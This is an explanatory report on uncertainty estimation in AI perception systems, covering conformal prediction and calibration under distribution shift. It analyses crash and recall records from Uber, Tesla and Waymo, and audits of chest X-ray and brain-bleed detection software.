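An ensemble of six networks takes about six times the computation of one, both in training and in use. Six dropout passes need only one trained network but can take nearly as much computation in use. If a car's detector took 50 milliseconds per frame and its computer had to run six passes one after another, each answer would take 300 milliseconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels more than 8 metres in that time. Running the networks in parallel avoids the delay but needs more memory and processing power, so *GroupEnsemble* (2026) ran its comparison ensemble one network at a time. Its own method puts five groups of object queries, the slots in which a detector proposes objects, into one network. *The Road to Safety* describes a similar compromise, the HydraNet,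 whose several output branches share most of one network.

In driving, the extra computation does not always improve the estimates. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested six-member ensembles and six dropout passes on nuScenes, without any distribution shift. The camera model's calibration error was 8.6 points for the single uncorrected network, 9.1 with the ensemble and 9.5 with dropout. Detection accuracy also fell, from 38.3 to 33.2 with the ensemble on a scale where 100 is perfect. The researchers attribute this to the step that merges the boxes from different passes, which tends to combine neighbouring cones and barriers. They also measured how often an object's true position fell inside the stated range. Averaged over all confidence levels, the stated and actual frequencies differed by 29 points for the ensemble, 36 for dropout and only 4 for a learned spread similar to the one described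 above.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Some methods check whether an input resembles the training data, whatever the model's answer. A common design works in three steps:

1. The developers run the training images through the network and store the feature vectors, the lists of numbers that its inner layers produce.
2. They summarise these vectors, for example by one central point per class or by a statistical model of where vectors are common and where they are rare.
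3. In use, the software compares each new image's vector with the summary and flags the image if it lies too far away.

The method needs no labels for the new images. It relies on two assumptions, that unfamiliar images have unusual feature vectors and that unusual vectors are a sign of errors, and either can fail. A network that has learned to tell dogs from cats by colour may give a white dog a feature vector similar to those of white cats, so the detector would not flag it. A new scanner may slightly change the texture of every image without affecting the network's answers, and the detector would then send scans to a radiologist for no benefit.

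*UQMIA* tests detectors by measuring how well their uncertainty scores separate deliberately corrupted and transformed X-rays from ordinary ones. A detector that recognises artificial noise in this controlled test may still miss a subtle change in a real scanner.

Beemelmanns and colleagues used unfamiliarity to adjust the confidence of each detection instead of flagging the whole image. They fitted a statistical model to the feature vectors of correctly detected training objects, then corrected the confidence for each new object according to how common its vector was. The statistical model took 9 milliseconds for a batch of 300 on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, and a simpler one took 0.6 milliseconds with nearly the same results. The chip in a car would probably be slower, but it would still need to run the detector only once.

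### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers in place of a single one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

1. Set aside *n* labelled cases that the model never saw in training, and choose a tolerated miss rate *α*, such as 10%.
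2. Give each case a score that is high when the model did badly, for instance one minus the probability it gave to the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position *k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉*, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score *q̂*.
4. For each new case, output every answer whose score would be *q̂* or lower.

Suppose a carmaker sets aside 19 labelled objects and chooses *α* = 10%. Then *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three highest scores are 0.58, 0.72 and 0.90, the 18th-lowest is 0.72, so the software outputs every class with a probability of at least 28%. If the model assigns an object 55% for pedestrian, 35% for cyclist and 10% for vehicle, the output is "pedestrian or cyclist". If it assigns 95% to pedestrian, the output is just "pedestrian".

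The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new object comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 20 positions in the sorted list. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or uncalibrated, though a bad model produces large and useless sets. The old and new cases must be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change the probabilities. Independent cases drawn from the same distribution meet this condition. Developers do the sorting before release, so the method adds only one comparison per class in the car.

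The share of sets that contain the right answer is called conformal coverage here, because "coverage" alone can also mean the share of cases a selective model acts on. With few calibration cases, a particular batch can give a *q̂* well above or below the ideal value. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the resulting conformal coverage. Its standard deviation works out at about 6.5 percentage points for 19 cases and about 1 point for 1,000, which is roughly the number they recommend.

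For a continuous output, the set becomes a range around the prediction. A bounding box has four coordinates, so Ries and colleagues gave each one a quarter of the allowed miss rate. For a miss rate of 10% per box, each coordinate's range must contain the true value 97.5% of the time. Ranges whose width varied with the network's learned spread were tighter than fixed-width ranges. Across three driving datasets, they improved a combined score for width and misses by up to 39% while keeping conformal coverage.

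### Why conformal coverage is an average

The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population split 90% to 10% between two groups. If the sets always contain the right answer for the large group and never for the small one, the guarantee still holds. No method can guarantee 90% for every possible input without further assumptions.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found that conformal coverage for photographs of seven skin conditions met the target overall, but was above target for harmless moles and below it for the other six, including melanoma. A separate calibration set for each condition would solve this, but there may be too few cases of rare conditions. Mehrtens and colleagues also ask whether a hospital that had enough labelled cases would do better to use them to improve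 the model.

Conformal sets are also a poor basis for deferral. Suppose a hospital acts on scans whose set contains one answer and sends the rest to a radiologist. If the only possible answers are "cancer" and "no cancer", 90% coverage could mean that 80% of scans get a correct single answer, 10% get a wrong single answer and 10% get both answers. It could also mean that 90% get both answers and 10% get a wrong single answer, in which case the hospital would act only on wrong answers. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a method that uses labelled cases to set a confidence threshold and guarantees, with a chosen probability, the accuracy of answers above it. This method can need many more labels. On tissue images, increasing the calibration cases from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the accuracy it could guarantee.

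### How calibration holds up under distribution shift

In a large early comparison, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that corrections fitted after training fell short under distribution shift, while ensembles stayed calibrated, according to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026). Many later studies used artificially corrupted images, so their results may not carry over to a real change of scanner or hospital.

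Roschewitz and colleagues tested calibration under real shifts by training 420 networks on eight image-classification tasks, four of them medical. The medical tests included mammograms from a different scanner and tissue slides from laboratories with different staining. Averaging three networks improved calibration under shift regardless of which correction the researchers used. Correcting each network by temperature scaling before averaging worked better on shifted data than correcting the average, but often worse on familiar data.

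For single networks, the best remedy was to add unrelated texture images to the calibration set, about one for every ten real images. This improved calibration under shift, even for medical scans, but often worsened it on familiar data. The added images probably lower the model's confidence in general, which reduces overconfidence at a new hospital but makes the model underconfident at the old one if it was already well calibrated there. In ensembles, adding textures often worsened calibration under shift as well.

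Mehrtens and colleagues are less enthusiastic about ensembles, citing comparisons in which neither ensembles nor dropout consistently beat the confidence of a single network. At least one of those comparisons tested how well the methods pick out errors, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues measured calibration, so both findings can be true.

In driving, Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted corrections on ordinary nuScenes recordings, then tested them on recordings with ten kinds of artificial corruption at three severity levels. The table gives the calibration error in points, averaged over the object classes.

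| Correction | Camera, ordinary | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, ordinary | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling, one value for all classes | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Isotonic regression, per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression, per class, adjusted for unfamiliarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The researchers write that standard corrections do little better on corrupted data than no correction. Their figures support this only for the camera model with one correction for all classes. Separate corrections for each class still removed over 40% of the camera model's error and about two thirds of the lidar model's. Adjusting for unfamiliarity helped a little more. It made a bigger difference when the researchers trained and calibrated the camera model on data from Boston and tested it on data from Singapore, reducing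 the error from 5.1 to 3.6 points. Roschewitz and colleagues found that a similar adjustment helped considerably on mammograms but had little effect on many other tasks.

Some detectors' uncertainty estimates barely rise when images differ from the training data. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested detectors trained on everyday photographs on unusual depictions of the same kinds of object, such as tattoos. On tattoos, the accuracy of one detector, Faster R-CNN, fell by about 76% and its average entropy nearly doubled. Another, RT-DETRx, lost about 69% of its accuracy, but its entropy rose only slightly. Tattoos are very different from road scenes, but the comparison suggests that a carmaker should test its own detector's uncertainty estimate rather than rely on results for another design.

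The medical evidence is patchier because few studies measure calibration. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of software that recognises standard views in pregnancy scans, and only 19 reported calibration. Among those, the median ECE was 0.08 on internal tests and 0.17 under shifts such as a different scanner manufacturer. The two medians may come from different sets of studies, so the effect of a new scanner could be larger or smaller than the difference between them.

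### When new data break the conformal guarantee

The rank argument fails if new cases tend to have higher scores than the calibration cases. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows this with nearly 50,000 recorded trajectories from nuScenes. A simple model predicted that each road user would keep its current speed and heading, and conformal prediction put a margin around the predicted path. The margin was calibrated on straight driving with a coverage target of 90%, but coverage was only 67% for turning vehicles. Methods that allowed for the shift from straight driving to turning raised coverage to about 90% on average.

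Calibrating the same model in Boston and testing it in Singapore made almost no difference. Its errors were below 23.9 metres for 90% of predictions in one city and below 23.7 metres in the other. The streets look different, but this model used only speed and heading. A shift breaks the guarantee only if it changes the scores, so how different the images look doesn't reliably show whether the guarantee will hold.

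A shift can also make the ranges too wide. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), a model calibrated on slow road users reached 99.8% conformal coverage on fast ones, against a target of 90%. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness and claims that the guarantee needs exchangeable data but not identical distributions. Exchangeable cases always have the same distribution, so the claim is wrong and the guarantee does not cover this result. A planner that leaves room for every position in an overly wide range will brake more often than necessary.

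Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides from three clinics and tested them on slides from two others. Conformal coverage met its target on new slides from the original clinics but not on slides from the other two. It also missed the target when the researchers kept the original clinics' images and changed only the proportion with tumours. Coverage differs between classes, so changing that proportion alone can change the average coverage.

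*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a more extreme failure in software that predicts kidney disease from patient records rather than images. On patients from a different source, conformal coverage was between 22% and 25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of these patients, and roughly three quarters of those answers were wrong. The paper suggests that hospitals track conformal coverage as a warning of distribution shift. This requires correct labels for a sample of new patients, so the warning can't come until those labels are available.

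Mehrtens and colleagues restored conformal coverage at the two new clinics by recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from them, without changing the model. Any other clinic whose images differ would need its own labelled set, and a clinic that changes its scanner might need a new one.

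## Self-driving: what the crash and recall records show

Official crash and recall records seldom give a car's confidence scores, but many describe what its software detected and what it did next, which is often enough to judge whether a better uncertainty estimate could have helped. In some cases the software had no sign that its perception was failing, while in others it had one but no part of the system acted on it. A better estimate would change little if the car perceived a danger correctly but responded badly. The records show ways these systems fail, but they can't be used to work out how often, because they cover only incidents that reached a regulator.

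### Uber in Tempe, 2018

The Uber test car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a dry, lit road when its radar first detected the woman crossing ahead. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software classified her from then on and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
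| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it erased her earlier positions and usually treated her as stationary at first. When it kept a classification long enough to predict movement, it projected that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, parallel to the car. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted her path from her measured speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never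 classified her as one.

If the software changes an object's class several times in about a second, it evidently cannot identify the object. Uber's system could therefore have used these changes as a signal of uncertainty, but the NTSB describes no component that did. A simple rule could have slowed the car whenever the class of an object ahead changed twice within a second. In Tempe, this rule would have slowed the car at some point between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. Whether the rule is practical depends on how often ordinary traffic would trigger it, which Uber would have had to measure.

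An early warning mattered because Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s², and braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that point the software still predicted that a bicycle would stay in the next lane.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. Even after the delay, it did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to brake fully only when the car could avoid a collision altogether. It planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and let the car brake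 hard even when it could only reduce the impact. By a rough calculation, full braking under the new limits, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have slowed the car to about 23 mph if the brakes had responded at once.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which might have served as an independent check, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brake controller had no way to prioritize one set of commands over the other. Uber later changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system active.

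The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The board did not name any of these software faults as the probable cause. The operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

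The board found that three failures by Uber contributed to the crash. The company did not adequately assess safety risks, did not oversee its operators effectively, and lacked measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The board attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors that the impaired pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk and that Arizona did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

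Uber had made the operator responsible for emergency braking. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact could hardly have helped an operator who was looking at her phone, and she would not have needed one if she had been watching the road. An uncertainty signal would have helped most if the car had slowed down by itself in response.

### Tesla's check on its own cameras

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so the person at the wheel remains responsible for driving. In November 2023, a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into that crash and three others in poor visibility. In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

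The investigation concerns what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, which Tesla introduced in mid-2021 when it began replacing radar with cameras alone. The software should recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view, and then warn the driver. It is a kind of uncertainty estimate, but it applies to the whole camera view, whereas a confidence score applies to one object, so it can be useful even when the car has missed an object and has no confidence score for it.

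By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, failed to warn the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. In additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. There may be more such crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented them from being identified uniformly.

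The system may have failed to detect the poor visibility, in which case it had no uncertainty signal, or it may have detected the problem but warned too late to be of much use to the driver. The published summary does not divide the nine crashes between these two failures. Tesla could address missed detections by training the system on more examples of glare and dust, but late warnings may call for a lower alert threshold or an automatic reduction in speed.

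Tesla began to develop an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This implies that it would probably have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

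In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 24 requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Among other things, the agency asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much later it disengages. These delays determine how much time the driver has left. A car travelling at 100 km/h would reach a dust cloud 100 metres ahead in 3.6 seconds. If recognition takes 2 seconds and the alert another half second, the driver has 1.1 seconds to respond before losing sight of the road.

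The agency also asked for the confidence value at which each alert starts, and for the numbers of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms. It could use these counts to calculate the system's sensitivity and specificity. It also asked about changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real cases.

Even a timely alert helps only if the driver notices it. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why. A driver can see fog or glare without an alert, but may not know how badly it affects the cameras. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene.

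Tesla states on its website that FSD (Supervised) requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. The company has also said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. When a post on X said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, chief executive Elon Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA has asked Tesla whether that reply and other public statements are accurate. A driver who believes Musk's reply has less reason to take over in fog when the car gives no warning.

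Musk has defended removing radar by arguing that cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information. An inaccurate second sensor can make a combined estimate worse, and if it often disagrees with the cameras, the car may brake unnecessarily. But this argument is strongest when the cameras work well, and the nine crashes happened in conditions that impaired them. Jalopnik points out that fog, dust and glare have little effect on radar. A car could rely more on radar when its cameras are impaired, but it would first have to detect the impairment.

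NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer. An engineering analysis often precedes a recall, but the agency appears not to have ordered a recall or closed the investigation so far.

### Waymo on a flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. The company recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads it might slow but not stop for such water, and driving into deep water can cause a loss of control.

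This is the clearest case in which the car had the right signal and responded wrongly. It recognised the water and slowed down as a precaution. Slowing may be sensible when the chance of deep water is small, since it gives the sensors more time to examine the water and a stopped car on a fast road could be hit from behind. But if the depth is still uncertain when the car reaches the edge, the car needs to stop or turn round. Waymo does not explain in the report why the car drove on. The planner may have underestimated the danger of deep water or overestimated the danger of stopping, or the estimated probability of deep water may have been too low. A better-calibrated estimate would have helped only if that probability was too low.

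The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict operations at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. These limits rely on the company to predict where floods will occur, rather than on the car to judge the depth of water. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA asked it to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

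Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. CBS News does not date the individual incidents, but the pause suggests that the April limits were not enough.

### Waymo in freeway construction zones

Waymo issued its June recall after its cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times. The company told NHTSA that its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix without recognising them, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The construction was planned, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars out despite the perception failure. Waymo's account gives no indication that the cars' software detected any sign of the error.

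Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, however, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The company gave two possible causes, which may have acted together: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first is a perception problem and the second a planning problem. A car that recognises the cones may still drive between them to avoid, say, slow traffic, and a better uncertainty estimate for the cones would not necessarily change that decision.

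Waymo's new software addressed both causes by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them more priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected a possible construction zone, so taking a precaution no longer required a confident detection. Waymo added ways to identify planned zones and to let remote staff help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips from 25 June.

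The incidents resumed in the autumn, when Waymo reported eight cases involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

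CBS News reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles will keep the freeway ban it imposed on 11 November until Waymo shows that its corrective action works, because the latest incidents happened after earlier fixes. Waymo then recalled the software in all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, but it had no permanent fix for the closed-lane problem by the end of the month.

Waymo described the incidents as largely isolated and said they involved no collisions or injuries. The company also claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if this claim is correct, the figure is an average over all kinds of driving and is weak evidence of how the cars behave in construction zones. The relevant rate is the share of zones that the cars handle correctly, which can't be calculated from the 13 entries because the June recall report doesn't give the number of zones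 the cars encountered.

A second November recall concerned police officers directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car had apparently perceived the signal correctly but then failed to keep following it. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Uber's software had a similar flaw, in that it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. In both cases, the software could have used what it had perceived a moment earlier to interpret a scene that had become unclear.

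### Predicting a failure before it happens

Researchers have used simulators to test whether uncertainty estimates rise early enough to prevent a crash. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Stocco, Weiss and colleagues used a simulator from the online school Udacity in which a neural network steers a car from camera images. They tested the car in conditions missing from its training, such as fog, rain and snow, and recorded when it crashed or left the road.

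Their monitor, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress ordinary driving images and then reconstruct them. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. The researchers set the alarm threshold using errors from ordinary driving and the false-alarm rate they would accept. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the failures, up to six seconds in advance.

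*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles in the same simulator. Both methods gave warnings several seconds in advance and outperformed an autoencoder monitor. Deep ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with relatively few networks. Ensembles did less well on nuScenes, where Beemelmanns and colleagues found that they made calibration slightly worse. But the tasks differ, because a monitor only has to assign higher uncertainty to the moments before a failure than to normal driving, which does not require good calibration.

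SelfOracle's longest warning was six seconds, which would be ample in many situations. At 45 mph a car travels about 120 metres in that time, almost three times the distance it needs to stop under Uber's original braking limits. But a designer has to plan for the shorter warnings. A one-second warning would have come too late to stop the Uber car before it hit the woman, although braking could have reduced its speed at impact.

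False alarms are harder to judge from a simulator because researchers deliberately create many failures there. Suppose a car on real roads has one dangerous perception failure in 1,000 hours, and a monitor that checks it every second catches 77% of such failures. If one in every 10,000 checks raises a false alarm, the monitor will produce about 360 false alarms in those 1,000 hours and, on average, fewer than one correct alarm. The car could slow down slightly at each alarm, but braking hard 360 times might cause more crashes than it prevented. Even a test with no false alarms is reassuring only if it covers many hours of varied driving.

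The simulated task is also much easier than city driving. The car follows a track with no other traffic, and one network controls its steering. A monitor that predicts when this car will leave the track in fog may not detect that a robotaxi has misread a line of cones on a clear day.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2022) compared a small physical car with a detailed simulation of the same car. They found important differences between the two, so a simulated test could not always replace a physical one. For some test conditions, though, the network's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict how the physical car would perform. This is evidence that uncertainty measured in simulation can be useful for predicting real-world performance, but driving a full-size car in traffic is very different from driving a small test car.

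Companies can come closer to real conditions by replaying sensor data from an actual crash. Uber ran its Tempe recordings through a September 2018 version of its software. It told the NTSB that this version would have correctly identified the pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. By the earlier calculation, this would have left ample time to stop.

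The replay used real images of the pedestrian, but Uber's engineers had changed the software partly in response to the crash, so a successful replay was weaker evidence than success on a crash they had never seen. Replays also become less accurate once the simulated car brakes, because the recorded sensor data still show the road from the original car's position. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the braking delay, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. That result does not show how often the same software would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph on busier roads.

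The simulator experiments are most relevant to Tesla's crashes because they tested whether the monitors could recognise trouble in conditions that included fog. They are much less relevant to Waymo's flood case, where the car had already detected the water but needed a better rule for what to do next.

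## Medical imaging: cases where a confident error goes unchecked

A missed finding in a medical image rarely leads to a report like the one that follows a car crash. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that hospitals report few problems with medical devices. Most of the evidence on confident errors therefore comes from audits and trials. The harm from such an error depends on who looks at the image afterwards. If software reports normal chest X-rays by itself, there may be no one who does. A radiologist normally still reads a head scan that software has checked for bleeding, and in breast screening the software's score can decide whether one or two radiologists read the image.

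### Normal chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Chest X-rays make up around 40% of diagnostic imaging, and the UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the country have waited more than 30 days for a report. Software that reported the clearly normal films by itself would leave radiologists more time for the rest. One such product, made by Oxipit, has a CE mark, the approval needed to sell a medical device in Europe.

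UK law does not allow AI to report medical X-rays on its own, because a human must sign off each report. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced". According to the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, about half of the National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England have chest X-ray software and every trust is due to get it by 2029, but only as a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists.

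The regulations also define a report as more than a description of the image. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. Software given only the X-ray could correctly call it normal with high confidence, but the patient could still miss a scan they need, and no uncertainty estimate for the image would reveal this.

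The largest UK test is a silent trial, in which software processes real patients' images but its results do not affect their care. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial product on 63,083 films from five NHS hospital sites over 12 months. The product classified 12,422 films (about 20%) as normal. Roughly 750 of these results appeared to conflict with the radiologists' reports. Experts reviewed the conflicts, excluded 412 cases in which language software had misread a report, and found 31 clinically significant misses.

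Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 out of all 63,083 films. But the product can only miss something on a film it classifies as normal. It classified 12,422 films as normal, so its miss rate among those was 0.25%, or one in 400. This rate matters more to a patient who receives a normal report that no radiologist has checked.

The same issue affects *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023), which tested software on films requested by family doctors. The software wrongly classed 36 films as normal, 0.77% of all examinations but about 4% of those it called normal. The radiologists who audited the study considered none of the 36 errors clinically significant. At a rate of one in 400, the roughly 900 films called normal would be expected to include only about two significant misses, so finding none does not show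 that this software was safer.

Both figures could be too low. The silent trial compared the software with radiologists' reports, so it could not count abnormalities that the software and the radiologists both missed. Most of the misses it found involved subtle or overlapping lesions, which radiologists also find difficult.

The threshold determines how much work the software saves. *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that software flagged 99.1% of abnormal films in a Danish study of 1,529 patients. Its specificity was only 28%, so a radiologist would still have had to read most of the normal films. A UK evaluation, *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, reports a specificity of 76% and 62 of 64 abnormal films caught. With so few abnormal films, the true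 sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to over 99%. Definitions of normal also differ between studies. Some include minor or long-standing changes, which lets the software clear more films with fewer apparent misses.

Radiology departments usually find errors by comparing reports from different readers. If no radiologist reads the films the software has called normal, there is nothing to compare. Nash and colleagues therefore propose that radiologists report a random selection of these films. Random selection matters because the software's confident errors have confidence scores similar to those of correct normal results, so choosing films by score would tend to leave the errors out.

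Suppose a hospital audited a random 5% of the 12,422 films in the silent trial, or 621 films. At a rate of one significant miss per 400 films, it would find one or two on average, with a 21% chance of finding none. An audit this small could reveal a serious failure but would provide little evidence about a modest rise in the miss rate. It would also give radiologists some normal films to read, which Nash and colleagues suggest doing because they worry that radiologists who see only abnormal films will lose their sense of what normal looks like.

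### Brain bleeds and the Ensembled Monitoring Model

Many commercial products give a yes-or-no answer with no confidence score, and hospitals cannot inspect the networks inside them. Most methods that estimate uncertainty from a network's outputs or weights therefore don't work on these products. Lechuga López and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates are not yet common in clinical applications.

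*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) presents the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), developed for such closed products. The EMM consists of five networks of different designs, all trained to detect bleeding on head CT scans. They process the same scan as the product, and the share that agree with its answer serves as an estimate of confidence in that answer. Unlike an ordinary ensemble, the EMM checks another model's prediction.

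The researchers trained the networks on 18,370 scans from a public dataset, and 41% of the scans showed a bleed. They tested the EMM with two detectors on 2,919 scans from Stanford, their own institution. One detector was a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, and the table gives the results for that product.

| Product's answer | All five networks agree | At least one disagrees | Total |
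|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed, correct | 632 | 151 | 783 |
| Bleed, wrong | 21 | 39 | 60 |
| No bleed, correct | 847 | 697 | 1,544 |
| No bleed, wrong | 117 | 415 | 532 |

The product missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds, or 40%. On 117 of these scans, all five networks also found no bleed, so the EMM made the wrong answer look more trustworthy. When the product and all five networks were wrong, the scan mostly showed either a very small bleed or something that closely resembled bleeding, such as a calcium deposit. In a separate analysis of 281 scans, blood volume was the strongest predictor of agreement when a bleed was present. The networks are therefore least useful for small bleeds, which the product is also likely to miss.

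The EMM lowers confidence in the product's "no bleed" answers only if all five networks disagree, and in its "bleed" answers if at least three do, so disagreement by one or two networks does not trigger a warning. The researchers chose these rules with radiologists to limit false alarms. They calculated the effect at different prevalences, assuming that radiologists would correct every error the EMM flagged.

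The next table converts their figures for "no bleed" answers into numbers per 1,000 such answers.

| Prevalence of bleeds | Missed bleeds | Missed bleeds flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 153 | 29 | 11 |
| 15% | 69 | 13 | 13 |
| 5% | 22 | 4 | 14 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the warnings bring a net benefit for "no bleed" answers only at 30% prevalence. But they count an unnecessary review as equal to a missed bleed, which seems far too pessimistic. At 5% prevalence, a radiologist would review 14 scans unnecessarily to find four missed bleeds. If a missed bleed is 200 times as bad as an extra reading, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule, the reviews are clearly worthwhile. The bigger weakness is that the warnings catch only about a fifth of missed bleeds at all three prevalences.

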